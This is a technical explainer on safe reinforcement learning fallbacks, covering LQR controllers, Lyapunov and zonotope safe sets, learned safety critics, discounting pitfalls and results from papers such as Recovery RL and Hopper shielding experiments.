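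Some systems have many equilibria. A cart can balance its pole anywhere on the track, and Bastani's fallback uses the equilibrium at the cart's current position. The dynamics are the same everywhere on the track, so he computes the controller and its safe set once and shifts them along. (It seems safer to keep the equilibrium fixed once the fallback has taken over. Bastani's definition picks the nearest one again at every step, and a state inside the safe set of one equilibrium can lie outside that of the next.)

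### From the dynamics to the gain

Close to the equilibrium, the dynamics are approximately linear:

$$x' - x_{eq} \approx A\,(x - x_{eq}) + B\,(u - u_{eq})$$

Each column of $A$ gives the effect of a small change in one state variable on the next state $x'$, and each column of $B$ gives the effect of a small change in one input. A designer with the equations can differentiate them to get both matrices. With only a simulator, she can move each state variable and input slightly up and then slightly down, and divide the difference between the two next states by the difference between the two values she tried. For 11 state variables and 3 inputs, this takes 28 simulated steps.

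The linear approximation gets worse farther from the equilibrium. For example, the torque from gravity on a pendulum leaning at an angle $\theta$ is proportional to $\sin\theta$, which the linear model replaces with $\theta$. The model overstates the torque by 0.7% at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and by 19% at 1 radian.

Next, the designer decides how to trade off deviations against effort. From here on, let $x$ and $u$ be the distances from $x_{eq}$ and $u_{eq}$. LQR minimises

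$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left( x_t^\top Q\, x_t + u_t^\top R\, u_t \right)$$

A large entry in $Q$ makes the controller correct that variable quickly, and a large entry in $R$ makes it use that input sparingly. Bastani notes that any positive definite matrices, such as the identity, will work.

The lowest achievable cost from $x$ then has the form $x^\top P x$. The matrix $P$ solves the Riccati equation, and the gain $K$ follows from it:

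$$P = Q + A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A, \qquad K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

In the original coordinates, the fallback policy is $u = u_{eq} - K(x - x_{eq})$. Solving the Riccati equation amounts to value iteration with the value function stored as a single matrix instead of a table. This method works if the inputs can influence every direction in which the system would otherwise drift away from the equilibrium.

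### An example with one state variable

Suppose a system has the dynamics $x' = 1.2x + u$ and the input limit $|u| \le 1$, and fails when $|x|$ reaches 10. Without control, any deviation grows by 20% per step. Let both LQR weights be 1.

If the cost from the next state onwards is $P x'^2$, the best input minimises $x^2 + u^2 + P(1.2x+u)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{1.2P}{1+P}\,x$$

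and inserting this input gives a new cost with the coefficient $1 + 1.44P/(1+P)$. Starting from $P=0$, repeated updates give 1, 1.72, 1.911, 1.945 and 1.951. The limit solves $P^2 - 1.44P - 1 = 0$, so $P \approx 1.952$ and $K \approx 0.794$. With this gain, the system follows $x' = 0.406x$ and loses about 59% of its deviation at every step.

This calculation left out the input limit. The law $u=-0.794x$ stays within the limit only for $|x|$ up to $1/0.794 \approx 1.26$. Within that interval, each step moves the state closer to zero, so the system never leaves the interval, which is therefore a safe set.

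Outside the interval, the designer can clip the input to its limit. For positive $x$ the system then follows $x' = 1.2x - 1$, which is smaller than $x$ as long as $x$ is below 5. All states with $|x|<5$ are therefore recoverable if the recovery horizon is long enough. Beyond 5, the deviation grows even under the full input. States between 5 and 10 are permitted, but the system cannot avoid leaving the permitted range from them, as with the car 35 metres from the wall.

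From $x=4$, the system needs eight steps to enter the safe set. The last row shows what happens if the true coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 1.2 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.56 | 3.27 | 2.93 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.42 | 0.70 |
| Coefficient 1.3 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.46 | 4.80 | 5.24 | 5.81 | 6.55 | 7.52 | 8.77 |

With a coefficient of 1.3, recovery is possible only below $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$. The state at 4 is therefore unrecoverable from the start, and the system fails at the ninth step even though the fallback uses its full input throughout. A short recovery horizon also limits recovery. Even with the correct model, a fallback with only five steps could recover from at most 3.5.

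The weights affect the size of the safe set. If the designer keeps $Q=1$ and varies $R$, the results are:

| $R$ | Gain $K$ | Share of the deviation left after one step | Input within its limit up to $\lvert x\rvert =$ | Largest tolerable disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.103 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.794 | 41% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 71% | 2.05 | 0.59 |

The last column gives the largest disturbance per step that cannot drive the system out of the interval in the previous column. A gentle controller has a larger interval in which the linear calculation applies, but it resists disturbances less strongly there. With clipping, all three controllers recover from the same states, those below 5, because they all use the full input when the deviation is large. This need not hold with several state variables, because the weights then also determine the direction in which a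 clipped controller pushes, and a poor choice of weights can leave it unable to recover from states from which another controller would recover.

### Why a good gain certifies nothing

The formula for $K$ uses only $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$. It omits input limits, state constraints, the size of disturbances and the error of the linear model, any of which can make the controller fail.

At $x=6$, the unclipped law gives $u=-4.76$, which would bring the state down to 2.44. The gain is optimal for a system with unlimited inputs, but the real system can apply only $-1$ and ends up at 6.2.

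If the model is wrong and the true coefficient is 1.3, the same $K$ still removes about half of the deviation per step near zero, and the interval up to 1.26 is still a safe set. However, the controller can no longer recover from a deviation of 4, and a designer who tested it only with small deviations would not notice.

Nonlinearity can be even more harmful. Suppose the true dynamics are $x' = 1.2x + 0.1x^3 + u$. Linearising at zero gives the same model as before, so $P$ and $K$ do not change. But recovery is now possible only from states up to about 1.85, instead of 5. From $x=4$, the system reaches 10.2 at the next step and fails.

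On the cart-pole, a common test case in control, an LQR controller can reach its input limit while the pole is still within its permitted angles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses LQR fallbacks for several simulated systems. For the cart-pole, it reports a gain of 7.28 on the pole's angle, with inputs limited to 1. An angle of 0.137 radians is therefore enough on its own to use the whole input, although angles up to 0.2095 radians are permitted. (This assumes that the gains follow the usual order, with the angle third. The paper's equations list the variables in a different order.) LQR ignores the length of the track as well as the input limit. The cart has to drive right to catch a pole that leans right, and the quadratic cost adds no special penalty for reaching the end of the track.

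### Lyapunov ellipsoids

The Riccati solution provides a natural candidate for a safe set. Under the linear model, the function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ falls at every step:

$$V(x') = V(x) - x^\top (Q + K^\top R K)\, x$$

A Lyapunov function is a function that decreases along every path towards an equilibrium. The states with $V(x) \le c$ form an ellipsoid around the equilibrium. If $V$ does not increase anywhere in the ellipsoid, the system cannot leave it. The designer then looks for the largest $c$ for which this condition holds for the real system.

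The input limits give a first bound on $c$. If $K_i$ is the row of $K$ for input $i$, and $\bar u_i$ is the amount by which that input can still change in either direction, the controller stays within the limit everywhere in the ellipsoid if

$$c \le \frac{\bar u_i^2}{K_i P^{-1} K_i^\top}$$

In the example, this gives $c \le 3.10$, which again means $|x| \le 1.26$. A state constraint of the form $a^\top x \le b$ gives a similar bound, $c \le b^2/(a^\top P^{-1} a)$.

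The error of the linear model also limits the size of the ellipsoid. For smooth dynamics, this error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance from the equilibrium, so its effect on $V$ shrinks at least as fast as the cube. The decrease in $V$ shrinks only as the square, so it outweighs the effect of the error in a small enough ellipsoid. Such a safe set therefore always exists around a suitable equilibrium, as Yun and colleagues prove for systems with limited inputs, but it may be too small to be useful.

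To find out how far the ellipsoid can grow, Bastani has a computer search for a polynomial $\lambda(x) \ge 0$ such that, for all $x$,

$$V(x) - V(f(x)) + \lambda(x)\,\big(V(x) - c\big) \ge 0$$

where $f(x)$ is the next state under the fallback. Inside the ellipsoid, the term with $\lambda$ is zero or negative, so $V(x) - V(f(x))$ cannot be negative and $V$ does not increase. Outside, the term can be as large as necessary, so the condition does not restrict what the system does there. A second condition of the same kind keeps the ellipsoid within the permitted states. Bastani includes none for the input limits, but a designer could add them in the same way.

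Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general. It is much easier to check whether it is a sum of squares of other polynomials, which guarantees that it is never negative. Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the method may find a smaller ellipsoid than necessary, but it doesn't find one that is too large.

This proof requires polynomial dynamics, but the cart-pole's dynamics are not polynomial. Bastani approximates them with a fifth-degree Taylor polynomial and acknowledges that the guarantee then no longer applies, although he expects the approximation to be accurate enough in practice. Restoring the guarantee requires bounding the approximation error and treating it as a disturbance.

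The calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables. For the cart-pole's four variables, the condition above has degree 10 and leads to a symmetric matrix with about 8,000 unknown entries. With 11 variables and the same degrees, the matrix would have about 9.5 million. Yun and colleagues report that sum-of-squares methods scale poorly with dimension and degree, and often produce sets much smaller than the largest possible one.

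### Disturbances and zonotopes

A disturbance that does not vanish at the equilibrium can move a system that is exactly at rest. $V$ then rises from zero, so it cannot fall everywhere, and the safe set must be large enough to contain the disturbance's effect. In the example, with a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step, any interval of size between 0.17 and 1.26 is a safe set, but no smaller interval is. Recovery is guaranteed only below 4.5, and getting back from $x=4$ can take eleven steps instead of eight.

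Errors in the measured state have a similar effect, because a measurement error of $v$ changes the input by $-Kv$. Goodall and Belardinelli assume Gaussian measurement noise, which has no maximum, so no bounded set can be safe for every possible error. In practice, designers ignore errors so large that they are very unlikely.

With several variables and disturbances, ellipsoids become awkward, because adding a set of possible disturbances to an ellipsoid generally does not give another ellipsoid. Many designers therefore use zonotopes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a zonotope as

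$$\{\,c + G\lambda : |\lambda_i| \le 1 \text{ for all } i\,\}$$

where $c$ is now the centre and the columns of $G$, called generators, are line segments that can be added up in any proportion. A rectangle is a zonotope with two generators. With a third generator in another direction, it becomes a hexagon.

Zonotopes suit this problem because the required operations are simple. Applying a matrix to a zonotope means multiplying its centre and generators by the matrix, and adding two zonotopes means adding their centres and combining their lists of generators. A program can use these operations to calculate every state the system could reach from a zonotope after one step under the fallback, given any possible disturbance. If all these states lie inside the original zonotope, the system can never leave it while the fallback is in control.

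Suppose a system under the fallback follows $x_1' = 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 + w_1$ and $x_2' = 0.5x_2 + w_2$, where each disturbance has magnitude at most 0.2, and both variables must stay between $-1$ and $1$. The full square is not a safe set, since $x_1$ can reach $0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1$ after one step. If the designer restricts $x_2$ to between $-0.75$ and $0.75$, the magnitude of $x_1$ after one step is at most $0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1$ and that of $x_2$ is at most $0.575$, so the smaller rectangle is a safe set.

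A computer can find such reductions automatically. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) gives each generator a scaling factor and uses convex optimisation to maximise the sum of the factors, subject to the system obeying its constraints over a chosen period. It maximises the sum instead of the zonotope's volume because the volume formula requires too much computation when there are many generators.

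For nonlinear systems, the program has to enlarge the set of next states to cover the linear model's error. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) calculates such enlarged sets with zonotopes. The program can safely overestimate where the system may go, but not the safe set. Goodall and Belardinelli use the AROC toolbox, which repeatedly applies the linear law, overestimates the set of states the system can reach and looks for a large safe set around the equilibrium. Their calculation for the cart-pole includes the disturbances and the measurement noise.

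Methods of this kind can handle linear systems with 100 dimensions. For one such system, *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) computes a set of states from which a controller can reach its target in 20 steps despite disturbances. The computation takes under 15 seconds on a standard computer. The method uses constrained zonotopes, which restrict how generators can be combined and can therefore take more varied shapes than ordinary zonotopes.

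### What the designer must know

In the one-dimensional example, the designer needs the coefficient 1.2, a bound on its error and the input limit. If the coefficient could be anything between 1.1 and 1.3, she assumes 1.3 and claims recovery only below 3.33. She needs the maximum size of the disturbances but not their probabilities, and she does not need to know how the system behaves outside the region where she wants to use the fallback.

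This is far less than the complete transition table that value iteration requires, but the local model still has to be accurate enough over the whole region for which the designer claims recovery. In the cubic example, the model has exactly the right coefficient at zero, but the controller still fails to recover from a state of 4. The designer can compute a gain from $A$ and $B$ measured near the equilibrium, but has to get the error bound from another source, such as known physical limits or tests at larger deviations. If the machine is unstable, even measuring near the equilibrium requires a controller that already keeps it upright.

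Goodall and Belardinelli describe their method as suitable for unknown dynamics, and the agent does learn the dynamics while it operates. But they assume that somebody supplies the linear fallback and its safe set beforehand. In their experiments, they calculate the fallbacks from linearised versions of the simulators, which means the designer uses a model of the system that the agent doesn't have at the start.

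Little knowledge is sometimes enough to design a fallback. In one task, a vehicle has to obey a speed limit. The fallback ignores the vehicle's position and slows it down, and the safe set includes every state within the speed limit. LQR adds little here over a handwritten braking rule.

### A one-legged robot that only stood

Goodall and Belardinelli also tried the approach on Hopper-v5, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward without falling. The agent observes 11 variables and controls 3 joint torques. The robot counts as safe while its torso is at least 0.7 high and leans no more than 0.2 radians, and no variable takes an extreme value. It starts almost exactly upright, with a torso height of about 1.25.

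They obtained $A$ and $B$ from the simulator by finite differences and computed $K$ with LQR. They then adjusted $u_{eq}$ until the standing pose was nearly stationary. To find the safe set, they started with a small ellipsoid and kept doubling $c$, testing each candidate with 256 simulated runs. Three candidates passed before one failed. They replaced the last ellipsoid that passed with a box and a polytope inside it.

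Such a test does not prove that the ellipsoid is safe. Even if none of 256 random runs leaves it, the 95% confidence bound still allows up to about 1.2% of its states to lead out of it. The test also included no disturbances. The theoretical guarantee assumes a true safe set, so it does not strictly cover this experiment.

The switching rule predicted the robot's motion with a learned Gaussian process model and a recovery horizon of 100 steps. It allowed a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per step, or at most 0.1 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The fallback intervened at every step. The robot never fell, which gave a safety probability of 1.000, and its return was 1,000 in all five training runs.

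The robot could earn this return without hopping, because it gets one point for every step in which it does not fall, plus a bonus for moving forward. Standing still for 1,000 steps earns exactly 1,000 points, and the fixed linear controller would have earned the same without any reinforcement learning. The task policy never controlled the robot, so the experiment does not test whether a fallback can protect a robot that is learning to hop.

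More training would probably not have helped. All the data came from a robot standing near one pose, so the learned model could not have become more accurate about hopping, and nothing would have made the switching rule more permissive.

No method in the comparison learned to hop both well and safely. Model predictive shielding and a later variant, which also use a fallback, scored 1,000 as well. Of two methods that constrain the expected cost, one scored 1,005 with a safety probability of 0.976, and the other scored 624 with a safety probability of zero.

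Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant interventions to the safe set, which they call "extremely small" compared with the robot's normal range of motion. The switching rule classified nearly all states as unrecoverable because the fallback could not be shown to bring the robot back into such a small set. Bastani observed a milder form of the same problem with the cart-pole. When he confined the cart to the safe set of its linear controllers, the pole never fell, but the cart hardly moved.

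The number of dimensions alone does not explain the result. Yun and colleagues use a small safe set around an equilibrium for a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. The quadrotor flies loops without violating its altitude limit because a learned policy brings it back to that set from far away. Unlike a quadrotor's smooth dynamics, a hopping robot's dynamics change abruptly whenever its foot touches or leaves the ground.

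While the foot is on the ground, the joint torques can push the body up or forward. In the air, they can change the robot's posture but not the path of its centre of mass, which is fixed until it lands. The matrices $A$ and $B$ for standing describe only the first situation. A linear controller based on them can also require forces that the ground cannot supply, since a foot can push against the ground but not pull on it. The finite differences also become unreliable near a change in contact, because a slightly larger test movement may lift the foot.

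Hopping and walking also have no equilibrium to return to at each moment. They are cycles, and a robot that tried to freeze in place would fall from most of the states in them. A fallback for a hopping robot may have to make it hop again to land in a position from which it can stand. For a walking robot, Bastani suggests using a separate recovery policy, which can be learned, to bring the robot to a stop, and then using the linear controller to keep it upright.

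## Learning the fallback online from costs

When nobody can write down the dynamics, an agent can learn a fallback by trial and error, much as it learns its task. The designer only has to supply a signal that marks failures. This suits robots that rely on camera images or handle soft objects, for which nobody could fill in a transition table. However, the agent needs data about failures to learn which actions lead to them.

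### The learning rule

The failure cost $c$ is 1 when the system enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. Besides the Q-function for its task, the agent learns a second one, the safety critic, which estimates the failure cost still to come. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$, it makes the correction

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,c + (1-c)\,\gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

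The fallback policy takes the action with the lowest $Q$. The method is Q-learning with a cost in place of the reward and a minimum in place of the maximum. The factor $1-c$ excludes any costs after the first failure. With no discount ($\gamma=1$) and exact estimates, $Q$ is the lowest achievable probability of failure, the same quantity that value iteration computes from a table.

The agent can need many failures to learn this. Suppose a system passes through four doomed states in a row before it fails, whichever of three actions it takes in each. Because of the minimum over actions, the last of these states looks safe until the agent has tried all three actions there and failed three times. The state before it takes three more failures, and so on. With one-step corrections, the agent needs at least 12 failures before it recognises that the first state is doomed. Replaying stored transitions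 can cut the number of failures to three.

Taking the minimum over actions also makes the critic too optimistic. Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a 10% risk of failure, and the agent has tried each of them ten times. There is a 98.6% chance that at least one action has never failed. The fallback then picks such an action, and the critic estimates its risk as zero.

### Choosing the cost

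A 0/1 cost is easy to provide, which is why Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, chose it over a graded one. It also has a clear meaning, because its undiscounted sum is a probability. But it is the same for a car one metre from the wall as for a car ten metres away, although the nearer car is in more danger. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a 0/1 cost lacks informative gradients, which makes learning harder. They recommend costs that rise as the system approaches failure, though these can make the safe set smaller than necessary.

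A graded cost can also change what the fallback does. In one experiment, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah has to keep its forward speed $v$ below 2. The cost is $v+10$, so running backwards as fast as possible minimises it. Standing still would also respect the speed limit, and it would interfere less with a task that rewards running forwards.

A policy that minimises the sum of graded costs can choose failure. Suppose a robot can either fall at once, at a cost of 1, or walk along a ledge for ten steps at a cost of 0.2 each and then be safe. If the episode ends when the robot falls, falling has the lower total cost, because the walk adds up to 2. Minimising the maximum cost over time instead of the sum fixes this, because the walk's maximum is only 0.2. The gas turbine method of Hans and colleagues and the safety margin in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability both score a path by its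 worst moment.

With a 0/1 cost and episodes that end at the first failure, the sum and the maximum of the costs are the same. They differ if the system carries on after a failure. A car that exceeds the speed limit for 50 steps has a sum of 50 and a maximum of 1. The sum makes sense if the duration of a violation matters, and the maximum if a single violation is already unacceptable.

### How discounting misleads

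With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain failure at step 100 has a discounted cost of $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. A 50% chance of failing at step 1, with no risk afterwards, has an expected discounted cost of $0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.495$. A learner that minimises the expected discounted cost therefore chooses the policy that is certain to fail. It makes the same choice whenever the certain failure comes at step 70 or later.

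Discounting causes this error only when every option carries some risk, or when the critic's errors are larger than the discounted cost of a late failure. A policy that never fails has zero cost at any discount, so a learner with an exact critic would still choose such a policy if one existed.

It can also cause the switching rule to accept unsafe actions. A rule that accepts any action with an estimated cost below 0.01 will accept one that leads to certain failure 459 steps later. A later test may still catch the problem in time, but not if a slow process such as overheating has already made the failure unavoidable.

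Designers discount anyway because it makes learning more stable. Each correction shrinks old errors by the factor $\gamma$, so the starting values eventually stop mattering. Without a discount, their effect can be permanent. If all estimates start at 1 and the system can stand still in some harmless state, the correction there leaves the estimate at 1, and the agent never learns that the state is safe. Starting the estimates at 0 instead makes every untried action look safe.

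### Counting late failures in full

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, studied tasks where an agent has to keep returning to a goal forever. Suppose one policy always succeeds and returns every two steps, while another returns at every step but has a 49% chance of getting stuck forever at the start. With an ordinary discount of 0.99, the reliable policy scores about 50.3 and the risky one scores 51. The paper proposed eventual discounting, which applies the discount only on steps when the agent is at the goal, so the time between visits no longer matters.

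Goodall and Belardinelli apply this to the failure cost. Suppose a failed system stays in the failure state and incurs a cost of 1 at every further step. Discounting starts only when the system fails, so the total cost is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for $\gamma=0.99$, however late the failure occurs. With this discounting, the policy in the example above that is certain to fail has a cost of 100, and the other has a cost of 50.

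In general, Voloshin and colleagues prove that

$$\big|(1-\gamma)V_\pi - \Pr(\text{success})\big| \le O_\pi \log(1/\gamma)$$

where $V_\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under eventual discounting and $O_\pi$ is the average number of visits to the goal in unsuccessful runs. For a failure cost, the failure state takes the place of the goal. A run that never fails never visits it, so $O_\pi=0$ and the cost is exactly proportional to the probability of failure. If episodes end at the first failure, eventual discounting is the same as not discounting at all. The problem with the starting values then returns.

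A finite horizon avoids that problem. Goodall and Belardinelli use one critic, $Q_{\text{safe}}$, to choose the fallback's actions and a separate set of values to measure its risk. If $k$ counts the steps still to go, the update is

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{c,\ Q_k(s',a^*)\big\}\Big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_{a'} Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

The maximum is 1 if the system has just failed and otherwise equals the risk over the remaining steps. Its average is therefore the probability of failing within $k+1$ steps if the fallback takes over after action $a$. The agent estimates this average from observed transitions.

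For the robot at the edge of the table in state E, suppose $Q_{\text{safe}}$ has correctly learned to choose "back". The risk of going back is then 0.1 over one step, 0.12 over two and 0.124 over three. Waiting once and then going back has a risk of 0.05, 0.145 and 0.164 over the same horizons. A short horizon can still make waiting look safer than it is, but it cannot make the fallback wait forever, because the horizon does not affect the fallback's choices.

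With a horizon of 50 steps, a certain failure at step 100 has an estimated risk of zero, which is a worse underestimate than the 0.366 that discounting gives. Each number of remaining steps also needs its own table of values, so a horizon of 30 steps needs 30 tables instead of one.

### Making late failures more expensive

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, keep ordinary discounting but increase the penalty for late failures to compensate. They use rewards instead of costs. The agent earns between 0 and 1 for every step on which it avoids failure, and more the farther it is from the failure states. If it fails at time $t$, it receives

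$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, this penalty is about $-101$ at step 1 and $-273$ at step 100. Discounted to the start of the episode, both are $-100$. The positive rewards add up to less than 100, so they can never make up for a failure. A state's value is therefore positive if the system can stay safe from there, and negative otherwise. The switching rule accepts an action if its value is above zero, and otherwise the fallback takes the action with the highest value. Sue and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe if the Q-function is exact.

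The penalty grows quickly, reaching about $-2.3$ million at step 1,000, so the method limits the length of training episodes. The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics. In a random system, an action with a 40% chance of immediate failure could otherwise lead to a long run of rewards near 1. Its value would be about $0.6\times100 - 0.4\times100 = 20$, so it would pass a threshold of zero.

A higher threshold makes the filter more cautious, which also helps against errors in the learned values. Sue and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to drive around a circular obstacle to reach a goal. They averaged the results over ten training runs:

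| Method | Average return | Share of episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Learned fallback | 7.08 | 100% |
| Lagrangian relaxation | 2.84 | 100% |
| Fixed penalty for failure | −2.10 | 100% |

The fallback earned the most reward among the methods without violations, but its lead over Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts a penalty during training, was only slightly larger than the spread between runs. The fallback's threshold of 67.38 came from a parameter search. The same filter protected task policies that had not trained with it. With it, a random policy had no violations, and the worst-performing policy, trained with PPO, stayed safe in 98.8% of episodes.

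They then tried the method on a soft silicone limb. Four metal coils bend the limb when an electric current heats them, and the limb can only cool passively. Its bending angle had to stay within 30 degrees. They trained the safety critic in a simulator fitted to data from the real limb. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees. With the threshold at 90, the real limb stayed within its limit, but the filter was very conservative.

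### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a fallback on a 0/1 cost and kept updating it while the agent learned its task. Training starts with a set of recorded transitions that include violations. The agent uses them to train a safety critic and a recovery policy before it acts for the first time. At every step afterwards, the critic estimates the discounted probability of failure for the task policy's proposed action. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The agent then updates the critic and both policies with the new experience. (The task policy learns as if the system had executed its own proposal.)

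The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version is a neural network that learns to choose actions with a low estimated risk. The model-based version learns to predict the next states, so it still needs no equations from the designer, and it plans a sequence of actions that keeps the critic's risk estimate low.

To collect violations, they placed the simulated agent at various positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In another task, a robot arm had to pull a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any. They guided the arm towards the block and added random movements when it was close, which made toppling likely.

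Recovery RL compares its method with five other safe learning methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. Its method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best on the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to both counts. Four of the five other methods used the same pretrained critic, which suggests that much of the advantage came from having a separate fallback.

A real surgical robot had to move the tip of its arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching red obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. The ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method, but this experiment had only three runs per method. The ratio is also a poor measure of the number of violations, since 1,000 successes with 100 violations score about the same as 100 successes with 10.

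Skipping the pretraining on the block task reduced performance sharply. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining reduced it much less. The experiments normally used 20,000 recorded transitions for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good results. So most of the benefit came from a modest set of failures collected in advance rather than from what the fallback learned online.

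The model-free recovery policy did much worse than the model-based one on the two block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to avoid the violation. The researchers suggest that the system could call a human supervisor at such moments instead.

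### Whose risk should the critic estimate?

The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of taking an action and then following the combined policy, which switches between the task policy and the recovery policy. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this can make the fallback intervene too often. To tell whether a state is recoverable, the critic should instead estimate what happens if the fallback takes over.

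The car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop, so full braking at 60 metres from the wall would certainly save it. Suppose that, early in training, the combined policy brakes too late in three out of ten approaches. A critic for the combined policy would correctly estimate a 30% risk at 60 metres, which exceeds a threshold of 1% and triggers an intervention. A critic for the fallback would estimate zero risk and let the task policy continue for up to one more second, until the car is 40 metres from the wall. The estimate for the combined policy also changes whenever the task policy does, even if the brakes and the fallback stay the same.

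The combined critic has the advantage of estimating the risk the system actually faces, and every step the agent takes provides relevant data. A critic for the fallback has to predict the outcome of manoeuvres that the agent rarely carries out in full. The combined critic's excess caution may also shrink during training, because more interventions make the combined policy safer, which lowers its estimated risk. The argument from the definitions shows that unnecessary interventions can happen, but not how often they do.

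### When minimising a cost is provably safe

Lederer and colleagues give conditions under which a policy that minimises an expected discounted cost is safe with a known probability. Let $V_\pi(x)$ be this cost from state $x$ under policy $\pi$, and let every failure state cost at least $\hat c$. If no cost is negative, $V_\pi$ is at least $\hat c$ in every failure state, so no state with $V_\pi < \hat c$ is a failure state. It remains to show that the policy tends to keep the system in these states.

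For this, there has to be some policy $\tilde\pi$ whose cost satisfies

$$V_{\tilde\pi}(x) \le \theta_1 c(x) + \theta_2 \quad\text{with}\quad \theta_1 < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat c > \frac{\theta_2}{1-\theta_1(1-\gamma)}$$

This is the simplest form of the condition, and a better lower bound on the cost of all policies can relax it. If a system's cost never changes, its total discounted cost is $c(x)/(1-\gamma)$. The bound on $\theta_1$ therefore requires that some policy can bring a high cost down. The designer does not have to know this policy, only that it exists.

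For example, let $\gamma=0.9$ and suppose some policy halves the cost at each step, but disturbances add 0.1. The cost then settles at 0.2. Adding up the discounted costs gives $\theta_1 = 1.82$ and $\theta_2=1.64$, so $\hat c$ must be greater than 2, which is the total discounted cost of staying at 0.2 forever. If a failure state cost no more than that, the critic's values could not separate it from staying at 0.2.

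A 0/1 cost can violate this condition. Suppose failure is permanent and has a cost of 1 at every step. A doomed state one step before failure has zero cost now, but its total discounted cost is $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. So $\theta_2$ has to be at least 9, while $\hat c$ is only 1. A graded cost can avoid the problem if it is already high in doomed states, for example because it depends on the car's speed as well as its distance from the wall.

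If the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees some probability below 1 of leaving the region in one step. How far below depends on the system. To calculate it, Lederer and colleagues use a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

$$R_\beta[V] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta V}\big]$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to rare, high-cost outcomes. If this measure of the next state's cost is at most $\xi$ throughout the region $V_\pi \le \bar\xi$, where $\xi$ is smaller than $\bar\xi$, the probability of leaving the region in one step is at most $e^{-\beta(\bar\xi-\xi)}$. With an exponent of $-6$, this bound is 0.25%, which guarantees only an 8% chance of staying in the region for 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a 99% chance would require an exponent of about $-11.5$. Raising $\beta$ alone does not solve this, because beyond some point no action satisfies the condition.

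The proof also requires a known probability distribution over the possible dynamics. The agent can train its fallback by ordinary reinforcement learning on models sampled from this distribution, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the distribution is.

In the Half-Cheetah experiment, the robot's body mass was uncertain. Stricter settings reduced violations and reward, as expected. The program enforced the safety condition only through a penalty, so violations still occurred. With the most permissive settings, the filter had about as many violations as the unprotected policy and earned significantly less reward, although Lederer and colleagues conclude that it exceeded the speed limit by less.

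### Preparing for the worst plausible model

An agent can also learn the model from data and train its fallback for the worst case that the data allow. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, use a model that gives a prediction $\mu(x,u)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma(x,u)$. They consider all dynamics within $\beta$ times the uncertainty plausible, where $\beta$ is now a scaling factor for the error bound. Any of them can be written as

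$$f(x,u) = \mu(x,u) + \beta\,\sigma(x,u)\,\eta(x,u), \qquad -1 \le \eta(x,u) \le 1$$

They call $\eta$ a hallucinated input, because it acts on the model like a control that does not exist in reality. A second policy learns to choose $\eta$ so as to cause as much cost as possible, while the fallback learns to keep the cost low:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_\pi \max_\eta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c(x_k)\Big]$$

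This turns a search over all plausible models into a game between two policies, which standard robust reinforcement learning methods can handle entirely in simulation. The game resembles the one against a disturbance in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that the size of the disturbance depends on the agent's uncertainty about each state and action.

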